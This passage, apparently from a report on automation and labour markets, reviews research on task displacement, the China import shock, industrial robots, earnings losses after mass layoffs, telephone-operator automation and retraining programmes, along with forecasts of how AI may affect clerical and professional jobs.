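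Suppose labour's share in car-making falls by 30 percent. If young men without degrees earn 40 percent of their pay in the industry and depend on its routine jobs 1.5 times as much as the average car worker, car-making adds 0.4 × 1.5 × 30, or 18 percent, to their displacement. If women with degrees earn 5 percent of their pay there and depend on its routine jobs half as much as the average car worker, it adds less than 1 percent to theirs.

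Displacement measured in this way accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the groups' relative pay in the United States since 1980. It also explains much of the growing pay gap between education levels, which Katz and Murphy had attributed to a trend in demand. On this account, people without degrees fell behind largely because machines took over their tasks, and the increasing usefulness of a degree mattered less.

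Labour's share can also fall because a firm has gained the power to raise its prices or because a union has lost members, so a fall does not always indicate automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for market power and the decline of unions, and still found the link with wages. The measure also reflects factory work more than office work, because labour's share fell a great deal in factories, so it gives a clearer account of operators' pay than of clerks'.

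Labour's share also gives them a way to measure the creation of new tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks* they treated a fall in an industry's labour share, beyond what changes in wages and equipment prices would cause, as displacement, and a rise as reinstatement. Their rates, as percentages of the demand for labour a year, are:

| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
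| 1947–1987 | −0.48 | +0.47 | −0.01 |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

A net loss of 0.35 percent a year comes to about a tenth over thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone cut the demand for labour by roughly 30 percent between 1987 and 2017, according to Gunn in *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. Total pay per head grew by 2.5 percent a year in the earlier period and 1.33 percent in the later one, and has hardly grown since 2000. Slower productivity growth accounts for part of the slowdown. But the figures show that the post-war balance between lost and new tasks ended after forty years, so it was not a law of economics. If AI speeds up displacement again, this record gives little reason to expect that new tasks will automatically keep pace.

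### Automation and jobs that pay above the going rate

Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere with the same skills, perhaps because of a union contract or because the employer pays extra to keep them. Economists call the extra pay a rent. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms have an unusually strong reason to automate these jobs.

For example, an operator might earn $30 an hour in a car plant but only $22 elsewhere. If a machine can do the work for $26 an hour, replacing the operator saves the firm $4 an hour, while the operator loses $8. Total output falls by $4 an hour because the machine costs $26 and the operator's work in another job is worth only $22.

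Acemoglu and Restrepo's data for 1980 to 2016 fit this argument. Automation accounts for 52 percent of the growth in inequality between groups, and the loss of such premiums makes up about a fifth of that, or ten percentage points. Within the affected groups, workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay lost the most, according to *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* (Dizikes, 2026). Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that this badly aimed automation cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation since 1980. The range is wide and depends heavily on their model, but it offers one reason why growth was so modest despite so many new machines.

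Office workers earn premiums too. A long-serving clerk at a bank or an insurer may be paid well above what a new employer would offer. By this argument, the bank or insurer has more reason to replace that clerk with AI than a small firm has to replace a lower-paid clerk who does the same tasks. According to the theory section, workers do worst when machines are only slightly cheaper than people, and premiums make firms more likely to install such machines.

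The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to American unions, argues in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024) that wages have grown slowly because deliberate policy decisions weakened workers' bargaining power, including decisions that let unions decline and the minimum wage lose value. It says technology has little to do with slow wage growth and distracts from the real causes.

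The middle of the job market shrank across 16 European countries with very different unions and wage laws, so American policy can't be the main reason clerks and operators became scarcer. A lower minimum wage wouldn't have made firms want fewer clerks either. But in France, for example, polarization did not bring anything like the American rise in wage inequality, which suggests that institutions strongly affected how far workers' pay fell behind. Automation and union bargaining also affect each other, because a union that wins its members higher pay gives the employer a reason to automate, and an employer that can automate is harder to bargain with. Few office workers in private firms have a union, so if AI lowers the value of their work, there may be little to slow the fall in their pay.

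### Two centuries of patents

Most of these studies infer technological change from its effects on jobs or pay. Liu and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Markets*, measured it more directly by matching the text of patents to descriptions of the work people did at the time.

A language model summarised each patent. Another model, which could search the web, listed the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, about fourteen per occupation and 84,393 in all. Software then scored how close each summary was in meaning to each task. A task counts as exposed to a patent if their score is in the top 5 percent, and an occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks. An early twentieth-century patent for a machine that tied threads on a loom, letting one worker replace about fifteen, matched thread makers and lace makers. A late twentieth-century patent for managing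 financial accounts matched accountants and auditors.

Over the following decade, employment in an occupation one standard deviation above the average for exposure (roughly the top sixth) grew 11 to 13 percentage points less than in an occupation with average exposure. Within the same broad sector, the difference was 4 to 8 points. Exposure explains only a few percent of the differences in growth between occupations. As the theory predicts, an occupation did better when its exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Employment also grew 8 to 10 points more per decade, across all occupations, in industries whose patent growth was one standard deviation higher.

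Inventors don't pick their targets at random, which could distort these estimates. If they concentrate on jobs that employers struggle to fill, exposure would reflect the job market as well as technology. Liu and colleagues addressed this with an instrument, a variable that affects exposure but should otherwise be unrelated to the jobs in question. They predicted patenting in each field from breakthroughs in other fields 5 to 20 years earlier. For example, breakthroughs in information storage led to a wave of computing patents in the 1980s and 1990s, and the storage research was not a response to the job market for payroll clerks. The estimates barely changed when they used only the part of exposure predicted this way.

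Liu and colleagues sorted tasks into manual, cognitive and interpersonal ones and estimated the effect of exposure separately for each. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with job losses in every period. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with job gains between 1910 and 1970, when a patent for a calculating machine made accountants more useful, and with job losses between 1960 and 2020. The shift from gains to losses is a fairly solid result, but the later negative effect is about half the size of the manual one and is not statistically significant in some versions of the test. Exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear effect in any period.

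That puts the start of office automation decades before AI. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026), Bryan Seegmiller, one of the four economists, calls it "a 50-year trend in the making." Polarization also began earlier than in most accounts. The study finds some sign of it between 1910 and 1960, and it gets stronger after 1980. Between 1980 and 2020, production, transport and construction jobs lost 2.1 percent a year relative to high-paid jobs, and technology explains 1.4 points of that. They lost 2.5 percent a year relative to low-paid services, and technology explains 1.6 points. Liu and colleagues calculated these shares from coefficients fitted to the same employment data, so the shares measure how well the model fits the past but don't test it on new data.

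They also followed age groups from one census to the next. For one standard deviation of exposure, an occupation's employment fell over a decade by more than 11 points among people who were already 46 to 65, about 9 points among new entrants and about 7 points among those aged 26 to 45. The decline therefore did not come only from young people choosing other careers while older workers stayed until retirement. Older workers probably held more of the skills that the new machines replaced, and they had fewer years left to learn others.

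The weakest part of the study is probably its task lists. Christina Patterson, in a comment published with the paper, notes that the model produced ten to fifteen tasks for nearly every occupation, whether or not the work was that varied. It might split a telephone operator's single core task, connecting calls, into plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. The lists also give every task equal weight, so concentrated exposure may only mean that a technology affected minor tasks and not the main one. If so, the finding that workers benefit by moving to their other tasks wouldn't apply to a clerk whose main task AI takes over. Liu and colleagues replied that they had found similar results in other work that weighted the tasks.

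### A forecast for AI

Liu and colleagues used their model to estimate the effects of AI over the next ten years. They assumed that AI can do any cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn, is half as effective at tasks that take one to five years, and can't do tasks that take longer. They also assumed that the cost of AI will fall by 14 percent a year, as the price of computers did between 1984 and 2015. As a check, they replaced their task assumptions with the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

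| Change in demand for one group relative to another, percent a year | Main forecast | With Eloundou scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks and technicians, against manual middle-paid jobs | −0.85 | −1.12 |
| Managers, against manual middle-paid jobs | −0.59 | −1.05 |
| Sales staff and professionals, against manual middle-paid jobs | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| Most educated occupations, against least educated | −0.65 | −1.21 |
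| Occupations with most women, against those with fewest | −0.53 | −0.56 |

For most of the twentieth century, technology favoured occupations with more educated workers, higher pay and more women. In the model, AI does the opposite on all three. Occupations with average levels of education, including many clerical jobs, would shrink the most.

The forecast shifts are smaller than the earlier loss of factory jobs. At 0.85 percent a year, clerical and technical jobs would lose about 8 percent relative to manual middle-paid jobs in ten years. By the study's estimates, technology reduced manual middle-paid jobs by 1.4 percent a year relative to high-paid jobs between 1980 and 2020. This comparison is rough because one figure comes from a simulation and the other from regressions. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks have already seen a steeper decline than the one forecast. By Autor and Thompson's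 figures, their numbers fell by about 1 percent a year between 1980 and 2018, while total employment grew.

The forecast's assumptions are probably too cautious. AI systems already do some work that takes people more than five years to learn, and the price of using a language model of a given ability has fallen much faster than 14 percent a year. Allowing for either would make the predicted shifts larger, particularly for professionals. The model also leaves out new tasks, which could make the shifts smaller.

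The forecast for women is open to doubt too. In the discussion printed with the paper, Michèle Tertilt questioned it because many women work as teachers, nurses and carers, whose jobs look hard to automate. Dimitris Papanikolaou, another of the four economists, answered that the forecast comes from the large number of women in clerical and administrative work.

All the figures are relative, so they don't capture changes that raise or lower employment in every occupation. Kellogg Insight explains that blue-collar jobs can make up a larger share of employment without increasing in number. Manual employment could rise relative to clerical employment even if both fell.

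That is a real possibility if AI also improves robots. In another published comment, William Kerr accepts the forecast for AI that does only cognitive work, but notes that firms are investing heavily in linking AI to machines such as robot arms and driverless vehicles. Once this is considered, he writes, "all bets are off" about which occupations face the most competition. The production, transport and construction workers who come out ahead in the model would then also compete with AI.

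## Comparing places: what imports and robots did to factory towns

National occupation records can't show what happened in the towns where plants closed. They also don't separate the effects of machines and imports, which both reduced factory employment in the same decades. Comparing places helps with both problems, because some towns made furniture, which China began to sell cheaply, while others made aircraft parts or had car plants with many robots.

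### How the comparison works

These studies divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties in which people live and work. Researchers give each zone an exposure score based on its industries in an early year, then check whether jobs and incomes changed more in zones with higher scores. This is difference-in-differences with a sliding scale of exposure instead of two groups.

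For imports, the studies multiply each industry's share of a zone's jobs by the national rise in Chinese imports of its goods, measured as a percentage of American spending on those goods, and then add up the results. Suppose a tenth of the workers in one zone make furniture and a tenth of the workers in another make aircraft parts. If the rise in Chinese imports equals 30 percent of American spending on furniture but only 1 percent of spending on aircraft parts, the first zone scores 3 and the second 0.1. The studies hold the overall share of factory jobs constant, so they compare these two zones with each other and not with a university town.

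Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more. In a housing boom, people buy more furniture from both China and North Carolina, which hides some of the harm from Chinese competition. Autor, Dorn and Hanson therefore used an instrument, as Liu and colleagues did for patents. They kept only the part of each zone's exposure they could predict from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, combined with the zone's industry mix ten years earlier. If Chinese furniture exports to Germany and Japan rise in the same years, Chinese factories have probably become better and cheaper. A furniture boom in all the rich countries at once would still distort the estimate.

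The comparison leaves out any effect imports had on every zone alike, including lower prices. According to *You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, many readers have mistaken these comparisons between places for estimates of the overall effect of trade with China.

### What imports did

Autor, Dorn and Hanson's first study, *The China Syndrome* (2013), covered 1990 to 2007. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with factory jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Few workers moved to other industries or other towns, and the share of people in work fell. Many economists had expected such moves to spread the loss thinly across the country.

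Chinese imports were still rising in 2007, so the study couldn't show whether the towns would recover once the rise stopped. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) followed the zones to 2019, nine years after China's share of the American market levelled off. Each extra percentage point of import exposure per decade had lowered the share of working-age people in factory jobs by 1.45 points by 2007, 1.90 points by 2015 and 1.79 points by 2019. The loss kept growing for about five years after the shock stopped, and very little of it had reversed by 2019.

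Other employers didn't make up the difference. The estimated effect on jobs outside manufacturing was close to zero, though with a wide margin of error. Between 2000 and 2019, income per head grew about 1.8 percentage points less in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Only immigrants and native-born people aged 25 to 39 left in noticeable numbers.

Cheaper goods offset some of these losses. Autor and his co-authors cite an estimate that implies Chinese imports lowered American consumer prices by about 1.25 percent. They calculate that even if every zone gained that much, 82 zones, with 6.3 percent of the population, ended up worse off.

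### Who got the new jobs

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses government records that follow individual workers from job to job in 43 states. These records show both how many jobs a zone had and who held them. The table gives the paper's estimates for a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average, relative to an average zone.

| Effect since 2000 (percentage points) | By 2010 | By 2019 |
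|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs, relative to population in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, relative to population in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, relative to population in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age population in work | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The factory loss amounts to about one manufacturing worker in seven. By 2019 the zones had gained more than twice as many jobs outside manufacturing, but only 6 percent of that growth came from workers moving from local factories to other local employers. Most of the new workers had been under 18 in 2000 or were immigrants in their first recorded American job. College graduates took more than 95 percent of the net gain in jobs, and women took nearly three-quarters. Native-born white and Black people without degrees bore almost all the net losses.

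More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in supermarkets and restaurants. About 62 percent of the net gain was in jobs in the bottom third of the national earnings range, and only 6 percent in the top third. The lost factory jobs had been much better. In 2000, 84 percent of manufacturing workers were in industries that paid above-average wages for a given level of skill, compared with 39 percent of other workers.

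The 2021 and 2025 papers reach different conclusions about this recovery, although they share three authors. The 2021 paper found no growth in other jobs and, if anything, a shrinking population in exposed zones. The 2025 paper found that the working-age population grew by about 5 percent more in a zone one standard deviation more exposed, or 3 percent after controls for earlier population trends. The job results differ partly because the 2021 paper divided jobs by the current population, while the 2025 paper mostly divided them by the population in 2000, which makes a zone that attracts newcomers look better. The 2025 paper also controlled for fewer of the zones' initial characteristics.

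Both papers find factory job losses and estimate a lower share of people in work. The evidence for the factory losses is much stronger than for the lower share in work, and the later paper's 2019 estimate of that share is not statistically significant.

### Robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, applied the same design to industrial robots, programmable machines that weld, paint or pack without an operator. They scored each zone's exposure by combining its industry mix with advances in robotics in each industry, measured mainly from European factories that had adopted robots earlier. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The zones most exposed after 1990 had followed similar trends to other zones before then.

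Each new robot in a commuting zone was associated with 5.6 fewer jobs there, according to NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of an early version of the study. The published estimate for the whole country is lower, at 3.3 jobs lost per robot, because robots also make goods cheaper for buyers in other zones.

The number of robots in the United States grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, to one per thousand workers, according to MIT Sloan. The increase was very roughly 100,000 robots. At 3.3 jobs each, they eliminated around 350,000 jobs, a small part of the factory decline. But this estimate leaves out computer-controlled machine tools and all the other automation that let fewer people make the same goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo's broader measure of displacement in manufacturing suggests that this other automation mattered much more.

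### Imports or automation

Robots and Chinese imports mostly affected different places. Car plants used the most robots, while the imports competed with makers of furniture, clothing, toys and electronics. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that a place's exposure to robots was only weakly correlated with its exposure to imports, so researchers can estimate the two effects on jobs separately, and they find that both are negative.

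The timing suggests that imports were a main cause of the collapse in factory jobs after 2000. China supplied 2.0 percent of the manufactured goods that Americans bought in 2000 and 7.9 percent in 2007. Autor and colleagues point out that technology did not suddenly speed up after 2001, and productivity growth slowed after 2004. But China's share was too small before 2000 to explain much of the decline between 1979 and 2000, so automation, other imports and changes in demand must explain most of it. Imports and automation also overlap as causes, since a factory losing customers to a Chinese rival has a strong reason to automate.

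Estimates of the number of American jobs lost to Chinese imports differ a great deal:

| Source | Jobs lost | Years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The China Syndrome* (2013) | About 1.5 million | 1990–2007 | Factory jobs |
| *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) | 2.0–2.4 million | 1999–2011 | Jobs in all industries, including suppliers |
| Press reports | About 4 million | 2001–2019 | Factory jobs |

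Rogelberg writes in the press that China accounted for 59.3 percent of all manufacturing job losses from 2001 to 2019, or about 4 million jobs. But factory employment fell by roughly 4 million in total over those years, so 59.3 percent of the losses would be about 2.4 million.

The percentage comes from the 2021 paper, where it means something else. The share of working-age people in factory jobs fell by 2.68 percentage points, and Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed 1.59 points of that, or about 59 percent, to Chinese imports. With about 200 million working-age Americans in 2019, 1.59 points is some 3.2 million jobs. That includes both jobs that disappeared and jobs that would have been added if factory employment had kept up with population growth. Using census data instead of employers' records, they got 50.9 percent, and their summary gives the midpoint of the two estimates, 55 percent.

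Most of the remaining gap comes from how much of the import growth each paper included. The 2021 calculation uses all of it, while the 2013 paper uses only about half, the part attributed to rising supply from China rather than American demand. Half of 3.2 million is 1.6 million, close to the 2013 figure.

The lower figures therefore look safer, but even they assume that a zone with no exposure lost no jobs to imports, which the method can't check. In a comment published with the 2021 paper, Bertrand (2021) questioned how much of the overall decline in manufacturing the China shock explains, but accepted that it may have done lasting harm to the hardest-hit communities. Some economists also count the jobs created by rising exports, and find that globalization as a whole raised factory employment in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues reply that this is hard to reconcile with how many factory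 jobs the country lost in that decade.

### The German contrast

Germany also imported a great deal from China, but it sold cars and machine tools to industrialising countries. The economist Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors studied German regions from 1988 to 2008 in *The Rise of the East and the Far East* (2014). Exporting regions gained more jobs than import-competing regions lost, leaving the country with an estimated 442,000 additional jobs. Nearly all of that gain came from trade with eastern Europe rather than China.

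German factories also use many more robots per worker than American ones. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth and co-authors found that robots reduced manufacturing employment but that new service jobs fully made up for the loss. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at about two manufacturing jobs per robot. Robots made existing factory workers more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new role in the same plant. The decline in factory jobs came from fewer openings for young people, more of whom went to university instead of taking vocational training.

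German unions and works councils, which have a say in dismissals, probably help explain why firms kept their existing staff. But American factories also shrank largely by hiring fewer young people. In the 2025 paper, reduced entry by people who were under 18 in 2000 accounts for more than half of the long-run decline in factory jobs in exposed zones. An office that adopts AI could shrink in the same way, by hiring fewer junior clerks.

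### How the damage spread

When a furniture plant closes, nearby firms that sold it plywood, screws and woodworking machinery lose orders. "Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s" (2016) found job losses in industries whose customers faced Chinese competition, but little effect on industries whose suppliers did. Laid-off workers also spend less in local shops and restaurants. House prices and property tax revenue fell in areas exposed to Chinese imports, leaving less money for public services. Lower house prices may also have led to fewer new businesses, because people often borrow against their homes to start one.

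The size of these knock-on losses varied by place. In zones where relatively few people had degrees, one extra point of import exposure lowered the share of people in factory jobs by 1.74 points and the share in any job by 2.47 points, according to Autor and colleagues. For every ten factory jobs lost in these zones, about four other local jobs were lost too.

Government payments rose in exposed zones but replaced little of the lost income. Most of the increase was in Social Security and Medicare, which mainly go to people who have retired or qualified as medically unable to work. Spending on programs for the poor hardly rose. For many people the public safety net therefore became a way out of the labour force, which may be one reason employment stayed low.

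Marriage rates fell in exposed zones, and more children grew up in poverty or with a single parent. Deaths from drugs and alcohol rose, especially among young men. Import competition had cut earnings most for low-paid workers, and more for men than for women, so men's weaker prospects probably explain part of the fall in marriage.

### Why it lasted

North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary are both in North Carolina, and both were among the 5 percent of zones most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age people in North Hickory worked in manufacturing and about 16 percent had a degree. In Raleigh-Cary, 17 percent worked in manufacturing and 34 percent had a degree.

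Autor and colleagues found that this difference in schooling mattered nationwide. Zones with few graduates lost jobs permanently. In zones with many graduates, the share of people in work eventually rose, but mainly because people moved away, and less because employers created jobs. By 2019, an extra point of exposure had lowered the working-age population in those zones by about 9 percent. It had no such effect in the less educated zones, so residents there competed for fewer jobs.

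Dependence on a few industries also seems to have made the losses worse. They were concentrated in smaller zones with a narrow range of employers, though the difference from other zones is mostly too uncertain to rely on. The surge of Japanese imports between 1975 and 1985 fits the same pattern. Researchers found no effect on employment rates in the places it hit, which had higher incomes, more graduates and more patents than the places that Chinese imports hit later.

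Chinese competition closed many plants in the same towns within a few years, so laid-off workers were looking for jobs during a local recession. Clerical job losses since 2000 were too scattered to have this effect, and jobs exposed to AI are also more spread out than factory jobs were.

The decline of coal mining also had long-lasting effects. The number of American coal miners fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000, mainly because of new mining methods and changes in the demand for energy. In 2006 the share of people in work was still lower in the zones that had depended on coal, and their populations began to shrink noticeably only well after 2000. By contrast, the zones that suffered most in the recession of 2007–09 had regained much of their employment by 2016, and their populations grew.

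## Following displaced workers over time

In towns hit by Chinese imports, the new jobs went mostly to younger people and immigrants, so local job counts are a poor guide to what happened to the people who lost the old ones. Researchers instead use linked earnings records, which combine the reports employers file on each worker for taxes or unemployment insurance, to compare each person's earnings before and after a layoff. Surveys are poorly suited to this because people forget old layoffs, probably the mild ones first.

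### What a mass layoff costs

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used such records for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. They selected workers who had spent at least six years with one employer and left between 1980 and 1986, after that employer's workforce had shrunk by 30 percent or more. The threshold matters because a healthy firm may dismiss its weakest workers, who would have earned less anyway, while a firm that cuts a third of its staff loses good workers too. The comparison group stayed with one employer throughout. The table shows average yearly earnings in 1987 dollars for people who left at the end of 1981.

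| Period | Displaced in late 1981 | Stayed with one employer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The earnings gap between displaced workers and other workers grew by about $5,200 between the late 1970s and 1986, which is the estimated loss. Displaced workers' own earnings fell by $2,100, and the other $3,100 is the earnings growth they missed as other workers' pay rose.

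Workers displaced from 1980 to 1986 were losing about 25 percent of their earlier earnings in the fifth year after displacement, hardly less than in the third. Their earnings had begun to fall about three years before they left, partly because of temporary layoffs. If the losses continued until retirement, they would be worth about $80,000 per worker, more than three years' pay. Unemployment explains at most a quarter of that. Nearly everyone in the sample had steady work again within eighteen months, but the new jobs paid less, so most of the harm doesn't show up in the unemployment rate.

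The 25 percent figure leaves out the quarter of long-serving leavers who never reappeared in the state's earnings records. Some had moved away or started a business, but others probably had no work. Counting them all as earning nothing would add about 15 points to the loss. But long-serving workers made up only about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally, and they had the most to lose. Losses were similar in Connecticut in 2000–2001 and in Washington State during the 2007–09 recession.

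Displaced factory workers who found another factory job were earning 17 to 19 percent less than expected after five years, compared with 38 percent less for those who left manufacturing. Even workers who stayed in the same narrow industry earned 17 percent less, so some of their old pay must have depended on the particular employer. It may have included a union premium, a reward for long service, or payment for knowing how one plant worked. Losses also depended on the local economy. The model's estimate of the fifth-year loss is 34 percent for people displaced in Pittsburgh during the slump of 1982 and 19 percent for those displaced in Philadelphia in 1985, when jobs there were plentiful.

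People displaced from finance, insurance and real estate lost only 3.5 percent after five years, compared with 40 percent in primary metals, which includes steel. The finance figure is based on only 183 people in a fast-growing industry, and it depends on the comparison group. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who kept jobs in the same industry, the loss was about 25 percent in both finance and metals. Steelworkers who kept their jobs had taken pay cuts, while the pay of people who stayed in finance had grown quickly. If AI slowed pay growth across the finance industry, its displaced workers might have losses closer to those of steelworkers.

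### Workers in industries that imports hit

Mass-layoff studies cover only people who have lost a job. In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2014) instead followed people whether or not they later lost the job they held in 1991. They used Social Security records for 508,129 people with steady earnings before 1992, identified each person's industry in 1991, and added up their earnings from 1992 to 2007.

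Autor and colleagues compared similar factory workers in industries at the 75th and 25th percentiles of growth in Chinese imports. Over the 16 years, the more exposed worker earned less in total, by an amount equal to 46 percent of one year's initial pay. Both worked for about the same number of years, but the more exposed worker earned roughly 2.6 percent less in each. Disability benefits replaced only about 5 percent of the lost income. The researchers also tested whether the later rise in imports was correlated with workers' earnings between 1976 and 1991, before most of that rise had happened. It wasn't, which makes it unlikely that these industries were simply in long-term decline.

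The average hides a large difference by initial pay, which they measured against other workers of the same age:

| Initial pay | Loss over 16 years, in years of initial pay | How much they made up elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | About 1.2 | None |
| Middle third | About 0.6 | About a third, at other factories |
| Highest third | Close to 0 | About a quarter at other manufacturers, most of the rest outside manufacturing |

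Relative to their pay, all three groups lost similar amounts of earnings from their original employer. High-paid workers made up the loss mainly by leaving manufacturing. Low-paid workers tended to move to other factories, where they often faced competition from Chinese imports again. Autor and colleagues suggest that these workers may have stayed in manufacturing because factories still paid them more than other employers would.

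The near-zero loss for high-paid workers is an average over everyone who worked in the industry, including people who never lost their jobs, so it doesn't mean that a layoff cost them nothing. High-paid workers were also more likely to leave before a mass layoff, probably often by choice. Earlier research found that those who lost their jobs in the mass layoff itself lost as large a share of their pay as other laid-off workers. Leaving early and having other jobs to go to seems to have protected high-paid workers.

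### When the old occupation asks for new skills

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills listed in nearly all online job advertisements to measure how much technology had changed each occupation. They found that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. For example, an accounts clerk who has used the same ledger program for twenty years might lose the job in an ordinary recession, find that advertisements for accounts clerks now ask for data analysis, which the old employer never needed, and take a worse-paid job on a shop till. According to the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, this effect comes from people leaving the occupations that changed most.

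The recession caused this clerk's layoff, and technology made it more expensive. AI could also make layoffs more expensive for office workers without causing more of them, and a count of the jobs that employers cut because of AI would miss that damage. The 45 percent may be somewhat too high, since employers can also ask for more skills when they have plenty of applicants.

### Telephone operators

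In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed automatic exchanges, which let callers dial for themselves, in over half of the country's telephone network. It usually converted smaller cities all at once.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that had switched with similar cities that hadn't. They also followed individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace women who had changed their names when they married. This let them distinguish women who already worked as operators from those who started later.

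Women who were telephone operators when their city switched to automatic exchanges were less likely to have a job ten years later than operators in other cities, and those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Older operators were especially likely to leave the workforce. Many women would have stopped work within ten years anyway, usually after marrying, which limits the average effect. The loss was greatest for those who wanted a career, because telephone work was one of the few careers open to them.

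The next generation did much better. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched, but young women overall were as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or took lower-paid jobs in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross see as evidence that employers found new uses for the available workers. Recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places that the Great Depression hit hard.

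This is some of the best evidence that an economy can replace the jobs lost when machines eliminate an occupation. But telephone operators made up only about 2 percent of employed young women, and the technology did only one task. The growth of office work also gave the next generation other jobs, including the secretarial work that AI now threatens. Office and administrative support rose from less than 12 percent of American jobs in 1950 to about 17 percent in 1980, then fell back to its 1950s level by 2019, according to NBER's *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022).

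The change was also slow nationally. AT&T took nearly a century to automate its switchboards, partly because almost everything else in the business depended on them, as Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Automatic exchanges were also profitable only in larger markets. The delay gave the national economy time to adjust, but it did little to help operators whose city switched overnight.

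### Computerised clerical work

Office software changed the content of clerical jobs as well as their number. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, studied advertisements for office support jobs from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When a firm began asking for new software for a particular job, it also asked for more skills and added tasks that higher-level office staff used to do.

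*Computerization of white collar jobs* then compares local labour markets. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of office technology reduced employment in office support by about 1 percentage point and raised the pay of graduates in those jobs by over 3 percent. Wages elsewhere in the local economy fell for people with and without degrees. Total employment rose, but the gains went mainly to women with degrees. Forsythe told the Illinois News Bureau that the growth came from the white-collar workers whom office support staff assist.

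Since these data don't follow individual clerks, they can't show whether a clerk without a degree learned the software and got a raise or lost the job to a graduate. The gains for graduates suggest that losing the job to a graduate was common. Forsythe also predicted that clerical jobs would be safer from further automation as they came to include more tasks. That is less likely if AI can attempt most of those tasks.

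### Retraining

If lost skills cause much of the damage, retraining is the obvious remedy. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance more than 60 years ago to give extra benefits and training to people who lost their jobs to imports. Leibenluft (2026) concludes in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that the program never reached many of the workers it was meant to help.

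Early evidence on training was discouraging. Jacobson and colleagues describe an experiment in New Jersey that randomly assigned unemployed people to a two-week job-search workshop, then randomly referred some of them to training. The workshop raised earnings by $450 over a year and cost a few hundred dollars per person. The training referral added no significant gain, although training cost at least $2,300. This may only mean that the courses were too short. Jacobson and colleagues calculate that even at a very good return of 12 percent a year, making up a loss of $6,000 a year would take $50,000 of retraining per person, about the cost of two years of full-time study including lost pay.

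Newer research is more favorable to the trade program. Workers who got its training earned more, according to the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets*. They were also much more likely to move to another commuting zone, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the training.

The most relevant study for AI is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which compares people who took federally funded training from 2012 to 2023 with similar people who got only job-search help. Trainees from highly AI-exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter afterwards, a gain about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained only about $1,040 per quarter. In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed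 workers had risen from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of over 23 million records from the same federal program, found few such moves. Participants rarely moved into work that was less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, because the DeepMind study measured exposure by how routine a job is, and a non-routine job can still be highly exposed to AI. According to the DeepMind paper, higher pay after training may also only reflect recovery from a bad spell. Hyman and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their comparison group was recovering from job loss too. But their main sample includes only people with earnings in every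 quarter they observed, so it can't show whether training helps people find work.

### Better-paid office workers

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* supports EIG's view that exposed office workers will cope better than factory workers did. It uses an index of how well workers in each occupation could handle a job change. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million score above the median on this index. Another 3.3 million, or 2.5 percent of the workforce, are highly exposed and badly placed to adjust.

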